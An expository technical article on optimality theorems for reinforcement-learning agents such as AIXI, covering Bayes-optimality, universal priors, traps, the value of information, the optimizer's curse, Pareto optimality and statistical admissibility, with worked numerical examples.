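# Optimality theorems for agents and what they guarantee about outcomes

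## Agents, environments, priors and AIXI

An optimality theorem for an agent is a proof that one rule for choosing actions does at least as well as every other rule, by some stated measure. The best-known agent with theorems of this kind is AIXI, a theoretical model that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and developed at length in a book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. Researchers use it as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats it as an upper bound on machine intelligence.

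A proof that an agent always chooses optimally may or may not imply good outcomes, depending on what "optimally" is relative to. We need some definitions to make that precise.

### The loop of action and percept

The setting is general reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward in environments about which the theory assumes very little. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ (such as a camera image) and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets and whose observations come from its sensors. The mathematics is the same whether the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks if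 the robot has reached a preset goal.

The history is the full record of what has happened so far:

$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$$

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur. It may choose at random, so in general it is a set of probabilities:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

An environment is the matching rule for the other side of the loop. It gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the action just taken:

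$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t)$$

The letter ν stands for any environment, and μ for the actual one. The probability of any history under a policy and an environment is the product of their probabilities at each step.

In this setting, the next percept may depend on the entire history of actions and percepts, whereas most work on reinforcement learning assumes that it depends only on the latest percept and action. An environment can therefore be an opponent who remembers what the agent did a thousand moves ago. The agent is still assumed to be separate from its environment, and the two interact only through actions and percepts. Leike points out that this is accurate for a program playing chess but often false for a real machine, which is part of the world it acts on.

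### Discounting and value

Rewards added up over an endless future can come to infinity, so the theory needs weights that shrink with distance in time. Geometric discounting, the usual scheme, multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is then its expected discounted reward from the present history onward. In the notation of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*:

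$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability under π and ν. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. With γ = 0.99, ten steps of full reward followed by nothing have a value of about 0.096, and all rewards after the first 459 steps together add less than 0.01. The choice of γ determines how much the distant future matters, and Genewein and colleagues note that no choice is uniquely correct.

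A utility function assigns each history a number for how well it went, and discounted reward is only one such function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines AIXI-like agents for a general class of utility functions, with reward as a special case.

### The truly optimal policy, and traps

A policy is truly optimal if, after every history, it has the highest value that any policy can have in the actual environment:

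$$V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t}) = V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) := \sup_{\pi'} V_\mu^{\pi'}(h_{<t})$$

Leike's conditions for a truly optimal policy to exist are mild: finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards, and discount weights with a finite sum. Such a policy takes later rewards into account. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) illustrates why this matters with chess, where an agent is rewarded only for winning the game and would play very badly if it maximized just the next reward. A truly optimal policy can still have a very poor result, because all policies are truly optimal in an environment where every action earns 0 forever.

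An agent that knew μ would face a planning problem, possibly a very large one, with a well-defined answer. The agents in these theorems do not know μ, and the optimal policy for one environment can do very badly in another. Hutter gives an example with two environments in which the agent's first action, 0 or 1, determines all later rewards. In μ₀, action 0 leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and action 1 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In μ₁ the two actions swap places. Nothing the agent sees beforehand distinguishes μ₀ from μ₁, so whichever action a policy takes first, it gets no later reward in one of the two environments. A policy that tosses a fair coin gets half the attainable value on average in each, which is not optimal in either. More computing power would not help, and neither would learning, because the agent can find out which environment it is in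 only after taking the action that determines its rewards.

Hell in this example is a trap, a low-reward situation that the agent cannot escape whatever it does later. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper about a software demonstration of these agents, defines traps in essentially the same way. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that the agent can expect to get from any state to any other in finite time, whatever policy it follows. General reinforcement learning drops this assumption because the real world contains traps, such as cliffs an agent could fall from.

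### Priors and mixtures

An agent that doesn't know μ can still work with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments. A prior gives each environment ν in $\mathcal{M}$ a positive weight $w(\nu)$ before the agent has seen anything. Bayes' rule then shifts weight toward the candidates that assigned higher probability to the percepts the agent actually received.

Suppose the class has two members and the only action is to pull a lever. A pull gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in the generous environment and 0.2 in the stingy one. The prior puts weight 0.25 on generous and 0.75 on stingy. After the agent pulls and receives a reward of 1, multiplying each weight by the probability of that reward gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for generous and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for stingy, a total of 0.35. Dividing by the total gives the new weights, about 0.57 and 0.43. A second reward raises the weight on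 generous to about 0.84. If one of the environments had given this reward with probability 0, the first reward would have reduced its weight to zero permanently.

The total of 0.35 is the probability of a payout by the agent's own reckoning, and it is a first instance of the mixture, written ξ. The mixture is the average of all environments in the class, weighted by the prior:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

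Here $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that ν returns the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$.

The mixture ξ is itself an environment, since it turns a history and an action into probabilities for the next percept, so policies have values in it. Leike shows that a policy's value in ξ is the average of its values in the candidate environments, weighted by the agent's weights after the present history. In the heaven-and-hell example with equal weights, either action has a value of about one half in ξ, but in the true environment μ it leads to either full reward or none. The value in ξ is an estimate, based on the agent's weights, of the value in μ, which is the reward the agent will actually get on average.

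### The universal prior

This leaves open which environments belong in the class and how much weight each should have. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer for the simpler problem of predicting a sequence. His answer uses a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. If the program's bits are chosen by fair coin tosses, any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and this probability is its weight. The programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

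Applied to agents, the idea gives every computable environment ν a weight of roughly $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for ν (its Kolmogorov complexity). Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 20 more bits than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) presents this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence with Ockham's preference for the simplest. However, program lengths, and therefore the weights, depend on the choice of machine, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a badly chosen universal prior AIXI may never converge to acting optimally.

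The universal prior is very good at pure prediction. Solomonoff compared the probability it gives each next bit of a binary sequence with the true probability, where the sequence is drawn from an unknown but computable distribution μ. The expected squared differences, summed over the whole infinite sequence, come to at most about $0.35 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. If μ has a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 350 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the errors must approach zero. Solomonoff's predictor only observes the sequence, and Hutter used the same prior for an agent whose actions change what it sees next.

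### AIXI

The construction takes one substitution. Start from the policy that would be truly optimal if μ were known, and put the universal mixture ξ where μ stood. AIXI is the resulting policy, the one that maximizes expected reward in a universal mixture. (Kim and Lee use the name more loosely, for the optimal policy in the mixture over any countable class.) Hutter's 2012 article writes it in one line, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting. In the notation used above, the agent's action at step $t$ is

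$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big(r_t + \dots + r_m\big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\, =\, e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long.
- The sum in front of it runs over every program $q$ that, when the universal machine $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, outputs exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Those include the percepts the agent has already received, so any program that contradicts the past drops out. Bayes' rule is at work here, in the form it takes when each candidate is deterministic. Noisy environments are covered too, as mixtures of deterministic ones.
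- $(r_t + \dots + r_m)$ is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life, along one imagined future.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs plan through all the futures in order of time. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best reply. The order matters, because a later action may depend on percepts that arrive before it.
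- $\arg\max$ at the far left picks the current action for which all of this comes out highest.

For example, suppose one step remains and only three programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and two of 12 bits. The short program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. Both longer programs do the reverse. Going left scores $2^{-10}$, and going right scores $2 \times 2^{-12} = 2^{-11}$, half as much, so AIXI goes left. If one of the 12-bit programs describes the real world, AIXI gets 0 where the optimal policy for that world gets 1, though AIXI has made no error by its own standard. Genewein and colleagues state explicitly that AIXI maximizes expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, and that it does not get the highest reward in each of them.

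### Realizability

Theorems that connect the mixture ξ to the true environment μ usually also assume that μ has positive weight in the agent's prior. This assumption is called realizability, or the grain of truth condition. Under it, ξ assigns any sequence of percepts at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that μ assigns it, so the percepts that μ produces can never drive μ's weight to zero.

AIXI's class contains every computable environment, so for AIXI the premise is that the world, as the agent perceives it, is computable. Leike defends this by arguing that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and that no evidence suggests otherwise. Genewein and colleagues describe the underlying conjecture about physics as widely accepted, and name Roger Penrose as a dissenter.

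Even if μ has positive prior weight, that weight can be very small. If the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits long, its initial weight is around $2^{-1000}$, and μ on its own has almost no influence on the agent's first actions. Evidence may raise the weight later, but the agent may enter a trap before that happens.

Every theorem about an agent of this type therefore holds relative to a prior, a class of environments and a utility function, all of which somebody had to choose. The agent's actions, however, have consequences in a single environment. Genewein and colleagues concede that critics may object to using average performance over all computable worlds to measure systems meant to be useful in this one. If an agent is provably optimal given those three choices, what follows about the world it is in?

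## Bayes-optimality as the best choice by the agent's own estimate

AIXI has the highest expected reward of any policy when the expectation is calculated with its own prior, the universal mixture ξ. This is the most basic optimality theorem for AIXI, and its proof is short because the theorem nearly restates the agent's definition. The same theorem holds for every agent that maximizes expected reward under its own prior, whatever that prior is, and on its own it implies very little about the actual world.

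### The theorem and its proof

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest value in the agent's own mixture. AIXI is the special case with a universal mixture. If several policies tie for the highest value, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) counts any of them as AIXI.

Write $\pi_\xi^*$ for a Bayes-optimal policy, and let all values be those at the start, before the first action. The theorem is that for every policy π,

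$$\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, V_\nu^{\pi_\xi^*} \;\ge\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, V_\nu^{\pi}$$

The proof needs one fact from the previous section, that a policy's value in the mixture is the prior-weighted average of its values in the environments. To see why this holds, take an agent with a finite lifetime, let $R(h)$ be the total discounted reward along a complete history $h$, and let $P_\nu^\pi(h)$ be the probability of that history under π and ν. The policy's action probabilities are the same in every environment, so $P_\xi^\pi(h)$ is the weighted average of the $P_\nu^\pi(h)$. Swapping the order of the two sums then gives

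$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_h \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, P_\nu^\pi(h)\, R(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_h P_\nu^\pi(h)\, R(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, V_\nu^\pi$$

The two sides of the inequality are therefore the values of $\pi_\xi^*$ and $\pi$ in $\xi$, and $\pi_\xi^*$ has the highest value in $\xi$ by definition. The same reasoning works for infinite lifetimes. It also works after any history if the updated weights replace the prior weights.

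This proof uses no facts about the actual environment μ. A different prior gives a different policy, which the same proof shows to be optimal under that prior, and a prior chosen for the purpose can make even a very poor policy Bayes-optimal. Hutter calls the optimality of an agent that knows μ "obvious by construction", and it is just as obvious when ξ replaces μ. AIXI also has the top score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, because that measure is a policy's value in the universal mixture, which AIXI is constructed to maximize.

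### When a best policy exists

The definition assumes that some policy attains the highest value, but sometimes none does. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example with two actions and no discounting. The agent receives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the first step at which it takes action 1. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, yet an agent that waits forever gets nothing. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, a best policy does exist, which is to act at step 4.

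Leike's conditions from the previous section (finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards, discount weights with a finite sum) rule out such cases. For any margin, however small, there is a step after which the remaining rewards add less than that margin to a policy's value, so two policies that agree up to that step have nearly the same value. There are finitely many deterministic ways to act until then, and a limiting argument shows that some policy attains the maximum. *Value Under Ignorance* extends the result to every continuous utility function. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if a long enough initial stretch of the history determines the utility to any desired accuracy.

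Bounds on utility also keep expected utility finite. Suppose a designer wants the agent to count one unit of utility for every saved life it observes, with no upper limit. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) proves that every policy then has infinite or undefined expected utility. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof assumes that utility depends only on percepts, that a program can find percept sequences with arbitrarily high utility, and that the prior resembles the universal prior.

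Expected utility can fail to converge because utilities can grow much faster than weights shrink. A program of 1,000 bits has a weight of about $10^{-301}$, but a program of that length can compute numbers like $10^{10^{1000}}$ and simulate a world with that much utility. The product of the weight and the utility is still enormous. De Blanc constructs an infinite series of environments, all consistent with the agent's history so far, that each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum does not converge. More evidence does not help, because the construction works after any history.

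An agent that ranks policies by expected utility then has no way to choose between them. De Blanc's possible solutions include considering fewer environments and dropping the assumption that utility depends only on percepts. De Blanc compares that assumption to caring about one's perception of family and friends and not about the people themselves. The simplest solution may be to bound the utility function. AIXI's rewards already lie between 0 and 1, but a designer whose goals have no natural upper limit has to impose one.

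### Plans that stay consistent

An agent that recalculates its best plan at every step might keep abandoning its earlier plans, as people do. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days would take $100 immediately over $110 a day later.

An extreme example is an agent that counts rewards at the present step and the next one equally and ignores everything later. It can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step it plans to wait and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it also counts the 3/4 available at the third, so it waits again. It waits forever and earns zero, although each choice was best by the standard it applied at that moment.

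Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if the discount weights it uses at each later time are a constant multiple of its original ones. If the weights depend only on how far ahead a reward lies, only geometric discounting keeps plans consistent. A fixed lifetime, as in Hutter's formula for AIXI, also keeps them consistent. Small deviations, such as rounding errors in a geometric scheme, do the agent little harm.

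Leike notes that, with consistent discounting, reaching a history does not change what a Bayes-optimal agent had planned to do there. The agent learns from its percepts, but its original plan already specified a response to each of them. A plan based on a mistaken prior can be just as consistent.

### Two worlds and a test

Suppose the agent's class contains two environments, world A with weight 0.9 and world B with weight 0.1, and its first action determines all later rewards. A safe action gives a reward of 0.8 at every step in both worlds. A risky action gives a reward of 1 at every step in A, but in B it leads to a trap where the reward is always 0. The risky action has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 in the mixture, compared with 0.8 for the safe one. The risky action is therefore Bayes-optimal, even though an agent that takes it will never receive any reward if B is the actual world.

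Suppose the agent can also run a perfectly reliable test that reduces the value by 0.05, which is about five steps of full reward at γ = 0.99. After the test, the agent takes the risky action in A and the safe one in B. The value of this policy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.93, so testing is now Bayes-optimal.

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Value in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action, no test | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
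| Safe action, no test | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Test, then choose | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Testing is not optimal in either world, because the agent would do better to take the risky action immediately in A and the safe action immediately in B.

The ranking depends on the weights. Without a test, the risky action's value equals the weight on A, so the safe action is better when that weight is below 0.8. If the test is available, it is the best option for any weight on A between 0.25 and 0.9375. An agent with a weight of 0.95 skips the test, because by its estimate the risky action is worth 0.95 and testing is worth only 0.94. This more confident agent is also Bayes-optimal, but it ends up in the trap if B is the actual world.

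If the test were free, a Bayes-optimal agent would never expect to lose by taking it. I. J. Good published a general proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets it out along with its forerunners, who include Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. Let $f(j,k)$ be the probability of test result $k$ times the expected utility of act $j$ given that result. Without the test, the agent must choose one act to cover all the results. With the test, it can choose the best act for each result separately, and

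$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side cannot be smaller, since an agent that has seen the result can still ignore it. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result. For example, a test that is right 60% of the time in either world is worth nothing to the agent with a weight of 0.9 on A. Even after a result that points to B, its weight on A is still about 0.86, so it takes the risky action. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.028, and a perfect one 0.08. Leike proves a related inequality for an agent with full knowledge of the environment. On average, such an agent can do at least as well as the best it could expect without that knowledge.

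Good's proof assumes that the information is free, that getting it does not change the outcomes of the acts, and that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and then maximize expected utility. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false without such assumptions. A box that explodes when somebody looks inside is a simple counterexample. AIXI treats looking like any other action and judges its dangers by the mixture ξ. The guarantee also covers only expected value. In world A, the 80% test gives the wrong result one time in five, and the agent that follows the wrong result gets 0.8 when it could have had 1.

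### Good decisions, bad outcomes and the long run

An agent that takes the untested risky action in world B gets a terrible outcome, even though its decision is good by the theorem's standard. How reassuring the theorem is depends on what the weights mean. Hutter points out that probabilities in this framework can mean either that the environment behaves randomly or that it is deterministic and the agent does not know which environment it is in. In the two-world example, the weights reflect the agent's ignorance. The world is A or B throughout, and no random process produces A nine times out of ten.

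A traditional defence of maximizing expected utility appeals to the long run. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician whose 1931 paper Torsell reconstructs, considered the idea that if probabilities equal the relative frequencies of events, then always choosing the greatest expectation brings the greatest total gain. This works well if, for example, the agent chooses between the risky and safe actions 1,000 times, with a single payoff each time, and each time an independent draw picks world A with probability 0.9. If the agent always takes the risky action, its average payoff will be close to 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so it will almost certainly exceed the safe action's 0.8.

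The conclusion can fail if any of those conditions does. If the draws produce A only 70% of the time, the risky action averages about 0.7 and does worse than the safe one, and more repetition only makes this more certain. If one draw determines the world for all 1,000 rounds, the risky action averages 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so repetition does not reduce the risk. Losses may also carry over between rounds. If a gambler stakes everything every round on a bet that triples the stake with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses it, the gambler's expected fortune grows by a factor of 2.7 per round, but the probability of having any money left after 50 rounds is about 0.5%.

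AIXI's situation resembles the single draw because it has only one life in one environment. The value it maximizes covers that whole life, so its luck cannot average out over many lives. The long-run argument has some force in environments that offer many independent gambles within a life, but none for a choice that may lead into a trap.

Hosiasson gave two arguments for why more evidence is better. In one, she assumed that probabilities equal frequencies and showed that a bettor with more evidence actually gains at least as much over many bets as one with less. In the other, she dropped that assumption and showed only that the bettor's expected gains, by the bettor's own probabilities, are at least as large.

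Savage's 1954 theorem supports expected utility without appealing to the long run. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain coherence conditions, the agent chooses as though it were maximizing expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. The conditions do not require the probabilities to be accurate. An agent that gives A a weight of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1 can both satisfy them, although without a test the first takes the risky action and the second takes the safe one.

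### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three alternatives that are all truly worth 0. An analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks it and believes its estimate will be disappointed by that much on average. With 100 alternatives, the average disappointment would be about 2.5. The disappointment shrinks when the true values lie further apart, which Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to some of the paper's other figures.

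Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. That is right for the three equal alternatives, where the analyst loses nothing by picking the one with the highest estimate. But the choice can also be bad if some estimates are much noisier than others, because a noisy estimate is more likely to be the highest by luck. Gelman agrees with a commenter that the winner's curse has a similar mathematical structure. The firm that bids lowest for a contract has very likely underestimated its costs.

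In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the analyst puts a prior on the true values and replaces each raw estimate with the average true value given the evidence. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the true values do come from that distribution. The correction then halves every estimate. The highest raw estimate averages about 1.20, so the highest corrected estimate averages 0.60. The alternative the analyst picks is also worth 0.60 on average, so the average disappointment is zero. But if the analyst uses this prior when all three alternatives are worth 0, the highest corrected estimate still averages 0.42, so the average disappointment is 0.42.

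A Bayes-optimal agent applies the remedy automatically, because its values in ξ are already averages given the evidence. If environments occurred as often as its prior implies, its average reward would equal its estimate. This is not guaranteed in the actual environment, especially if the agent's class omits that environment. Maximizing tends to select policies whose estimates are too high because of the prior, and an agent that compares a vast number of policies has many chances to find one whose estimate is far too high.

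The two-world example shows why the errors do not cancel. Suppose that, over many choices, A occurs only half the time, but the agent gives it a weight of 0.9. Without a test, the agent takes the risky action, expects 0.9 and gets 0.5 on average. Now suppose A occurs 90% of the time and the agent gives it a weight of 0.6. The agent takes the safe action, gets the 0.8 it expected, and never finds out that the risky action would have yielded 0.9 on average.

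## Pareto optimality and admissibility

Bayes-optimality depends on a prior. Pareto optimality is a way of judging policies without one. A policy π is Pareto optimal in a class $\mathcal{M}$ if no other policy π′ does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one:

$$V_\nu^{\pi'} \ge V_\nu^{\pi} \ \text{ for all } \nu \in \mathcal{M}, \qquad V_\rho^{\pi'} > V_\rho^{\pi} \ \text{ for some } \rho \in \mathcal{M}$$

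If such a π′ exists, it dominates π. In the two-world example of the previous section, all three policies in the table are Pareto optimal, because in any pair of them, each does better than the other in one of the worlds. Pareto optimality does not rank these three, but it rules out a fourth policy that runs the test and then takes the safe action whatever the result. That policy has a value of 0.75 in both worlds, while taking the safe action without the test has a value of 0.8 in both.

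### Every policy is Pareto optimal if the class is large enough

Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), proved that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal in any class whose members all have positive weight. Suppose some policy π dominated the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi^*$. Averaging the values with the prior weights would then give

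$$V_\xi^{\pi} = \sum_\nu w(\nu) V_\nu^{\pi} > \sum_\nu w(\nu) V_\nu^{\pi_\xi^*} = V_\xi^{\pi_\xi^*}$$

This is impossible, because $\pi_\xi^*$ has the highest value in ξ by definition. The weights must be positive for the strict inequality to hold. An agent with zero weight on world B would be indifferent between two policies that differ only in B, and might pick the worse one.

Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

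To see why, take any policy π and a rival that supposedly dominates it. The rival does better somewhere, so the two must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Take the shortest such history, and let $k$ be the step at which they first disagree. Now construct an environment μ that works as follows:

- For the first $k-1$ steps, it returns the percepts in that history, whatever the agent does.
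- If the agent's action at step $k$ is the one π takes, every reward from then on is 1.
- If it is any other action, every reward from then on is 0.

Both policies earn the same rewards before step $k$. With geometric discounting, the difference in their values is therefore

$$V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\text{rival}} = \gamma^{k-1} > 0$$

If γ = 0.99 and the policies first disagree at step 100, π is ahead by about 0.37. The rival does worse in μ, so it does not dominate π. A program for μ only needs to store a finite history and one action, so μ is computable and belongs to the class even if π is not computable. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments". Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose at random, by having μ reward an action that π takes with higher probability than the rival does.

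The same trick makes the wasteful policy in the two-world example Pareto optimal. We add a world C in which the test result indicates A. The agent gets full reward in C if it tests and then takes the safe action, and nothing otherwise. Any policy that matches the wasteful one in C must also test and take the safe action after that result, so it gets only 0.75 in A and at most 0.75 in B. This works however implausible C is, because Pareto optimality doesn't depend on how likely each environment is.

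These environments are also simple. Besides heaven and hell, μ needs only $k$ states to track the position in the history. If the policies disagree at the first step, μ is one of the two environments in Hutter's heaven-and-hell example. Pareto optimality is therefore just as trivial in much smaller classes, such as the class of all environments with finitely many states. AIXI is Pareto optimal there, but so are a policy that always takes the same action and one that minimizes expected reward.

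### Prediction without action

Pareto optimality has more content for a predictor that watches a sequence and cannot influence it. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, considered predictors that assign probabilities to the next symbol from an unknown source. The mixture's prediction $z_i$ for symbol $i$ is the weighted average of the probabilities $p_{\nu i}$ that the candidate sources assign to it. For any other prediction $r_i$, the squared errors satisfy

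$$\sum_\nu w_\nu \Big[\sum_i (p_{\nu i} - r_i)^2 - \sum_i (p_{\nu i} - z_i)^2\Big] = \sum_i (r_i - z_i)^2$$

The right side is positive unless the two predictions are identical. Any other prediction therefore has a larger error than the mixture for at least one source.

Suppose the source is one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.2. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.9 is off by 0.1 for the first coin and 0.7 for the second. A prediction of 0.8 is off by 0 and 0.6, so it dominates the prediction of 0.9. Pareto optimality rules out every prediction above 0.8 or below 0.2. The mixture can produce any prediction strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 with some choice of positive weights.

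Hutter's result also depends on how one measures error. It holds for squared error, for relative entropy and for the expected loss from decisions based on the predictions, but it can fail for the sum of absolute differences. For example, suppose three equally weighted sources give three symbols the probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). By this last measure, the mixture's distances from the three sources are 0.4, 0.4 and about 0.13. A predictor that copies the third source has distances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so it dominates the mixture.

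A very large class makes Pareto optimality weak for prediction too. If the class contains every computable source, then for any prediction and any rival there is a source to which the prediction is closer, but the prediction is then nearly correct for that source. When an agent acts, an environment can attach any later reward to any action, so a policy can outperform its rivals in μ without being right about anything. A single action can determine all later rewards, whereas a predictor that makes a mistake still sees the same next symbol as every other predictor and can correct itself.

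### Admissible rules in statistics

Hutter noted that statisticians have a closely related concept, admissibility, and asked under what conditions every Pareto-optimal strategy comes from a Bayes mixture. Abraham Wald had studied the same question for statistical decisions in the 1940s.

In Wald's setting, a decision rule turns data into an action, such as an estimate. The rule's risk in a given state of the world is its expected loss in that state. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. This is Pareto optimality with states in place of environments and low risk in place of high value.

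A complete class theorem identifies a set of rules that a statistician can safely choose from. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) proved that, under weak conditions, for every rule outside a certain class there is one inside it whose risk is no higher in any state. The result is simplest with finitely many states and finite losses. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) explains that every admissible rule is then Bayes-optimal for some prior, and that every rule that is Bayes-optimal for a prior with positive weight on all states is admissible. Hutter's short proof above also establishes the second claim.

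The two-world example can illustrate a geometric proof of the first half. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its value in A and its value in B. An agent can choose between policies at random, so the attainable points form a convex region. Each point on the region's upper-right edge lies on a straight line that has the whole region on one side, and the slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which the point is best.

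Suppose a fourth policy has a value of 0.96 in A and 0.50 in B. None of the three policies in the table dominates it, but randomizing between two of them does. An agent that takes the risky action untested with probability 0.2, and otherwise tests and chooses, has values of 0.96 in A and 0.60 in B. The fourth policy is therefore inadmissible, and no prior makes it Bayes-optimal.

With infinitely many states, Wald's theorem needs further conditions. One version in Duanmu and Roy requires the states to form a closed and bounded set, the probabilities and losses to vary continuously, the set of actions to be suitably compact, and each prior to have a unique Bayes-optimal rule. Without some condition on the actions, there may be no admissible rule. For example, if an agent must name a number greater than 0 and at most 1, and its loss is that number, then no rule is admissible because naming half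 as large a number would always give a smaller loss.

Some admissible rules are limits of Bayes rules but not Bayes rules themselves. Suppose a statistician estimates an unknown number θ from one measurement $x$, whose error is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The obvious estimate, $x$ itself, is admissible for squared error but not Bayes-optimal for any prior. If the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance $K$, the Bayes estimate is $\frac{K}{K+1}x$. This is half of $x$ when $K = 1$ and $0.99x$ when $K = 99$, and it approaches $x$ as $K$ grows. For a broad range of problems, including ones where the loss is strictly convex and grows without limit as the estimate does, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules.

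The converse is false, as Charles Stein discovered in 1955. Suppose there are $d$ unknown numbers, with one independent measurement of each, and the loss is the total squared error. Using each measurement as the estimate of its own number has a risk of $d$ whatever the true values are. It is again a limit of Bayes rules. But if $d$ is 3 or more, the estimator that Willard James and Stein later published has lower risk for all possible true values:

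$$\hat\theta = \left(1 - \frac{d-2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right) x, \qquad \text{risk} = d - (d-2)^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right]$$

Here $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared measurements. Measurement errors make this sum larger on average than the sum of the squared true values, and the estimator compensates by shrinking every measurement toward zero. With ten numbers whose true values are all 0, the risk falls from 10 to 2. The gain becomes small when the true values are far from 0, but it never disappears. It applies only to the total risk, so the estimate of any one number can get worse. The James–Stein estimator is also inadmissible, because its shrinking factor can turn negative, and replacing negative factors with 0 reduces the risk further.

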